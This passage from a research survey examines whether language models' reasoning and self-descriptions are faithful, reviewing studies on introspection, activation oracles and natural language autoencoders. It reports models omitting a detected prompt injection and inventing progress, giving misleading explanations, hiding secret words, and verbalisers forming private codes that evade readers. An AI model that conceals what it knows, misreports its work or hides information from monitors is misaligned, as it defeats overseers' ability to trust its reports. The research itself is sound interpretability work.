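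A model's written reasoning may also have little effect on its answer. Researchers can test this by cutting the text short or inserting an error and seeing whether the answer changes. The results vary with the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* reports evidence that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, but that their reasoning tends to be faithful when they need it to perform well. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* argues that the role of written reasoning depends on how difficult the task is. Tests that use easy questions with misleading hints are therefore a poor guide to how models use written reasoning on hard problems.

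More favourable evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. Other models then predicted what each model would say about a similar case that differed in at most two details. They made each prediction once with the explanation and once without it. If *A* is the accuracy with the explanation and *B* the accuracy without it, the explanation's normalised gain is

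(*A* − *B*)/(1 − *B*).

For example, if an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 76%, it removes 6 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 20%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11% to 37% depending on the model. The researchers reached the same conclusion from written reasoning as from explanations addressed to users.

Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access. But a model that matches another on one case may follow different rules on others, so it is a rather weak outside observer. A person or model that had studied many of the first model's judgements might explain them better, and a fair test would need to include one. The observers in the studies by Morris and colleagues, by contrast, could see all of a person's choices.

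Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

An explanation can also predict behaviour well without describing the process. If Claude says it adds by carrying the 1, a reader can correctly predict its answer to 37 + 59, because carrying the 1 and Claude's two pathways both give 96. The gain that Mayne and colleagues measured helps predict what a model will do, but it is weaker evidence about how the model does it.

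Activations can help answer that question. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) uses J-lens readouts to compare a model's internal activity with its reasoning as it writes. On questions from the TruthfulQA test, faithful and unfaithful reasoning followed different paths through the network, and the difference was spread over many layers.

The J-lens can also reveal things that a model could have written but didn't. In a safety test, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for recent research and received fabricated results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded one of its research teams. The J-lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" as the model read the results, but its reply mentioned none of these concepts and instead reported invented research progress. Training had presumably given the model a tendency to leave them out. A missing pathway is an unlikely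 explanation, since the concepts were already in the J-space.

If training causes such gaps, it might also reduce them. *Position* (2026) proposes rewarding models for written reasoning that fits their behaviour. The method changes the factors described as decisive in the reasoning and checks whether the model's answer changes as the reasoning implies. A model could pass this test by describing its computation better, or by changing its computation to fit the description.

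Gurnee and colleagues produced a change of the second kind in Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained it to discuss ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They then showed it transcripts in which an AI agent had fabricated a software bug, and asked it for a progress report without asking it to reflect. The training lowered its average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 means presenting the fabrication as real. The score rose to 0.22 when the researchers removed 176 J-lens vectors for words related to ethics and reflection, so training the model on what to say when asked to reflect had also changed the activity that guided its behaviour when it wasn't asked.

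## Models trained to describe activations

Researchers have also trained models on accurate descriptions of their own behaviour and activations. If models describe themselves badly mainly because nothing in their training rewarded good descriptions, such training should make their descriptions much more accurate.

### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained models to answer questions about what they would do. For example, a model might have to give the second character of what it would write if asked to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model had to answer without writing anything down first. Training on 30,000 examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of prompts from 32.6% to 49.4%.

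The researchers also trained other models on the same facts, to test whether they could predict a model's behaviour as well as the model itself could. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Extra examples barely helped a model predict another's behaviour, and its accuracy levelled off at about 35%.

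*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that a model might predict itself better than another model does only because the two models differ. A British person can predict how other British people will spell "colour" better than an American can, without access to their minds. Binder and colleagues partly answer this with another experiment, in which they changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude's answers and on no questions about itself. Where its answers had changed, GPT-4o predicted the new ones 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7% of the time, so its predictions weren't just memorised facts about how it used to behave.

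Binder and colleagues suspect that the model silently works out its reply and then reads off the second character. This would explain why it couldn't predict the sentiment of a film review it would write or the name of a story's main character, since it can't compose a whole review or story before choosing its first token. If they are right, the model is reporting a property of its output but not how it produced that output, just as someone who multiplies 24 by 36 in their head can say the answer is even without explaining how they multiplied.

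### Reporting the weights behind a choice

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked models about the causes of their choices, much as Morris and colleagues had asked people. They invented preferences for 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, always chose between flats, using a random weight between −100 and 100 for each of five attributes, such as ceiling height. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. They then used each model's new choices to estimate the weights it was using, and asked it in separate conversations to report them.

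The table gives the correlations between the reported weights and the weights that the trained models used.

| Who reported the weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The original model, before it learned the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| The model after it learned the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same model after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The models couldn't have guessed the random weights from common sense, as the original models' results confirm. For the last row, the researchers showed each model the right weights for half of the characters and tested it on the other half. This training also improved the models' reports about choices where the researchers hadn't taught them preferences, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

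These figures approach the averages of 0.80 and 0.86 for people choosing homes, but the comparison is rough. Morris and colleagues calculated a correlation for each person, while Plunkett and colleagues calculated a single correlation across all the characters.

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models were introspecting. When the models learned to choose as Macbeth would, they may also have learned to describe his preferences. Training would then explain both the choice and the report, but the report wouldn't depend on what happens during the choice. One way to check would be to alter the activity that makes the model favour high ceilings and see whether its report also changes.

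### Explaining one's own features

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models on facts about their internal workings. They started with features of Llama 3.1 8B, here meaning directions in its activations. An automated method had already given each feature a short description, such as "city names". The researchers fed a feature into a copy of the model in place of a word and trained the copy to write the description. They also trained other models to describe the same features.

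The explainers received two scores, each out of 100. The first measured how closely their descriptions of new features matched the existing descriptions. The second measured how well their descriptions of whole activations predicted which words would produce similar activity.

| Explainer of Llama 3.1 8B | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
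| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with a translation between the two models' activations | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Reusing the description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

Llama 3.1 8B explained its own activations better than a model nearly nine times its size. But Llama 3 8B, an earlier release, explained them just as well, and the larger model improved greatly once the researchers trained a translation between the two sets of activations. An explainer therefore seems to need activations in a format similar to those of the model it explains, and a close relative of that model has them too. Under Song and colleagues' test of privileged access, such a relative would count as an outsider that does equally well.

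Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B to report the effect of hints. Given multiple-choice questions with a note such as "Hint: A", it had to say whether its answer would change without the note, and to what. Its answers were completely right 8.9% of the time before training and 83.4% afterwards. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same facts about Qwen, reached 58.1%. Researchers have found that models can leave hints out of their written reasoning, and these results suggest that the omission is largely a limit of training. However, Qwen could have succeeded by answering the question again while ignoring the hint, which would show whether the hint changed its answer but not how.

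Another of their results is harder to explain this way. The researchers replaced some of a model's activations for "Paris is the capital of" with activations from "Rome is the capital of", then asked the model whether its answer would change, and to what. After training, Qwen was completely right about its own answers 64% of the time, up from 5%. Llama reached 54%.

### Asking questions about an activation

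Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of a model to answer any question about its activations. The question contains a placeholder token for each activation. If *h* is the placeholder's own activation at an early layer and *v* is the activation to be read, the researchers replace *h* with

*h*′ = *h* + |*h*| · *v*/|*v*|.

Here |*h*| is the length of the vector *h*. The formula rescales *v* to the same length as *h* before adding it, so activations from different layers are added at a similar strength. The training set had about a million examples with known answers, such as whether a film review was positive or which words came just before the activation.

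One test of the oracles used models trained to play Taboo, in which a model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool for reading a model's internals. The oracle had been trained only on the original model, before the Taboo training, and the word wasn't in the text.

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that an oracle does worse if it trains on the secret-keeping model itself. In one set of tests on versions of Qwen3 8B, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret named it 71% of the time, and those trained on a model with the same secret only 35%. A simple classifier could still find the word in these oracles' activations, so they had received the information but had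 learned not to report it. Perhaps they learned this because the secret was present throughout their training, so it never helped them tell one right answer from another.

### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle can train only on questions whose answers researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by checking whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the activation. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress something and restore it. In a natural language autoencoder, the compressed version is a piece of English text:

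1. The researchers take an activation *h* from one layer of a model, typically about two-thirds of the way through.
2. A copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives *h* in place of a word and writes a description *z* of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Another copy, the reconstructor, contains only the layers up to the one that *h* came from. It reads *z* and produces a vector, *R*(*z*).
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring *R*(*z*) closer to *h*. It also rewards the verbaliser for a close match, which makes it more likely to write similar descriptions in future.

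Both copies therefore learn to reduce the same loss, the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation:

*L* = E[|*h* − *R*(*z*)|²].

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which compares this loss with the error from always guessing the average activation *m*:

FVE = 1 − *L* / E[|*h* − *m*|²].

Suppose the activations were the single numbers 1, 3, 5 and 7. Their average is 4, and always guessing 4 gives an average squared error of 5. If every reconstruction missed by 1, the loss would be 1 and the fraction of variance explained would be 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

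The loss doesn't require *z* to be readable, and an untrained copy writes nonsense when given an activation. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise many texts, focusing on what a model reading each one would be "thinking about". They trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the summaries. This brought the fraction of variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4. Training on the loss then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. A penalty for departing too far from the original style kept the text in English.

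The descriptions can reveal steps that a model leaves out of its answer. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool rigged to return 492 instead of 491. Claude answered 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 before it used the tool and relied on that answer. An attribution graph, made by a separate method, confirmed this.

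The researchers also tested whether the described activity affects what Claude does. As Claude wrote a rhyming couplet, the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and adjusted related words, then used the reconstructor to convert both versions into vectors. When they added the difference between the two vectors to Claude's activation, the second line ended in "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit" about half the time.

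### Descriptions that fit but aren't true

The verbaliser often gets details wrong. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for example, it named a source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about details, and that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training.

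The loss does little to discourage such errors. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used one released reconstructor to judge which of two descriptions better fitted an activation. The verbaliser's own description fitted better than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was a copy with one claim changed to something false, the original fitted better only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This second test covered only 35 cases, so it is weak evidence that the reconstructor can tell the two apart.

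Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed 1,517 specific claims in descriptions of an open model's activations, one at a time. The reconstruction of the activations from these descriptions clearly depended on only about 2% of the claims. The true share is probably higher, because a similar test often missed a topic known to be in the activation. The reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto hid the content words, so it relied mainly on the gist of the descriptions.

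Dingeto's conclusion that most of the specific facts were missing from the activation may be too strong, because Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different texts almost surely give different final vectors. The facts may leave traces too faint for a classifier to find or for the loss to reward. Either way, the verbaliser has to fill the gaps, and as a language model, it has learned which details are likely in a given kind of text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it could describe things the activation doesn't contain.

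Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies the activation, not that it correctly explains what the activation does. Similarly, a library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing its plot. The mouse experiment shows that the activity affects the rhyme, but it still doesn't establish whether "plan" is the right word for that activity.

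This objection concerns explanations more than full reports, since anyone with access to the library can use a shelf mark to find the book. In principle, a reconstructor could recover an activation exactly from a description full of false sentences. Something like this happened in all five standard training runs of Dingeto's small artificial models. The verbaliser produced false words that served as a private code, which the reconstructor trained with it could decode but an independent reconstructor could not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in their models, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely reduced the fraction of variance explained.

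A description could also score well by quoting the input. The reconstructor is built from the model's own early layers, so if it could read the original text, it could compute nearly the same activation. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a reconstructor on just the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, and it explained 64% of the variance. A high score can therefore come partly from information about what the model read, rather than about what the model did with it.

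### Why information goes unsaid

Verbalisers also leave out information in the activations. In a safety test that gave Claude Opus 4.6 an opportunity for blackmail, Claude sometimes wrote that it might be in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of activations right next to these statements didn't mention the suspicion. They also worry that a model may be unable to put some information into words. For example, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour might be unable to name the trigger, even if other tools could detect it.

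Bazzani and Mossing studied such omissions in Qwen3 8B. They asked it to identify a blogger's age group, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, it did better when given descriptions of its activations than when given the text itself. The activations apparently contained information that Qwen used to predict text but didn't report when asked.

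The researchers improved the method by giving the verbaliser activations from 28 layers and a summary of earlier positions. They also added a short final stage of training in which another model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. This made the descriptions more accurate, but when they used the same reward throughout training, the verbaliser learned to avoid errors by being vague. Scores on every test improved during the first 100 rounds of training. With further training, the descriptions became less informative about mathematical methods and historical periods, even as the reconstructions kept improving.

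The researchers suggest three reasons why a description might omit something useful. The activation may not contain it, or training may be the limit, either because the loss doesn't reward reporting it or because the verbaliser hasn't learned to report it yet.

None of their changes improved judgements about whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. This may be because the judgement depends on what Qwen would have answered without the hint, and an activation may record only what happened with it. The explainer trained by Li and colleagues could answer a similar question because it was given the whole problem and could work through it again.

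Denamganaï suggests rewarding descriptions that let a reader distinguish true accounts from closely matched false ones. Dingeto instead trains the model being described, so that simple classifiers can read chosen facts from its activations. In the small artificial models, new verbalisers then stated those facts correctly almost every time. In a pretrained model with 160 million parameters, they were right 44% to 46% of the time, and almost never without the training. This closes part of the gap, but it requires changing the model being described and works only for facts chosen in advance.

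### Describing a whole answer

A natural language autoencoder describes one activation, from one layer and one position in the text. A 200-token answer from a model the size of Olmo 3, with 32 layers, produces 6,400 activations. At 500 tokens each, describing them all would take 3.2 million tokens. Writing out the activations' numerical values would take about 25 million tokens. The descriptions would therefore be about eight times shorter, but they would leave perhaps 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained. As with the J-space, a share of the variance isn't the same as a share of the information.

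This estimate could be too high, because neighbouring activations have a lot in common. Bazzani and Mossing averaged activations over a stretch of text and described the average. When Qwen had made up a fact, averaging over the invented passage made the description more likely to reveal the fabrication. But in the Taboo game, averaging hid the secret word, which showed up mainly at the start of the reply. A summary of a whole answer would probably lose many such brief signals.

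The descriptions are meant to explain what the activations mean, which a reader with the model's weights couldn't learn just by rerunning the model.

### Is the describer part of the system?

In the experiments by Binder and colleagues and by Plunkett and colleagues, the same network produced the behaviour and the report, although training had changed it. A natural language autoencoder uses one network to do the task, another to describe it and a third to check the description. Li and colleagues also kept the original model fixed and trained a copy, and they accept that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense.

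A describer that starts as a copy of the model is still a separate system. If one laptop analysed the memory of another from the same factory, we wouldn't call the result a self-report. The describer also doesn't need to come from exactly the same model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found that autoencoders trained on four open models also worked on lightly retrained versions of them, with noticeably worse reconstructions only for the largest model.

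But we could count the model and its describer as one larger system. The oracles that Karvonen and colleagues trained on open models are the original weights plus a small set of additions that a computer can switch on and off. A single machine could pause, save an activation, switch on the additions and describe what it had just been doing. That seems to count as a self-report, since it is close to a person reporting a recent thought. Like the hibernating laptop, the machine would be reporting a frozen state.

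The report would still leave out the describer's own activity. A describer with 32 layers produces 16,000 new activations when it writes a 500-token description, and describing those in the same way would take another eight million tokens. This regress doesn't prevent a good description of the original activation, but mistakes in the undescribed part of the system can go unnoticed. Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles failed in that part. They had the secret word in their own activations, and the researchers needed another tool to find it.
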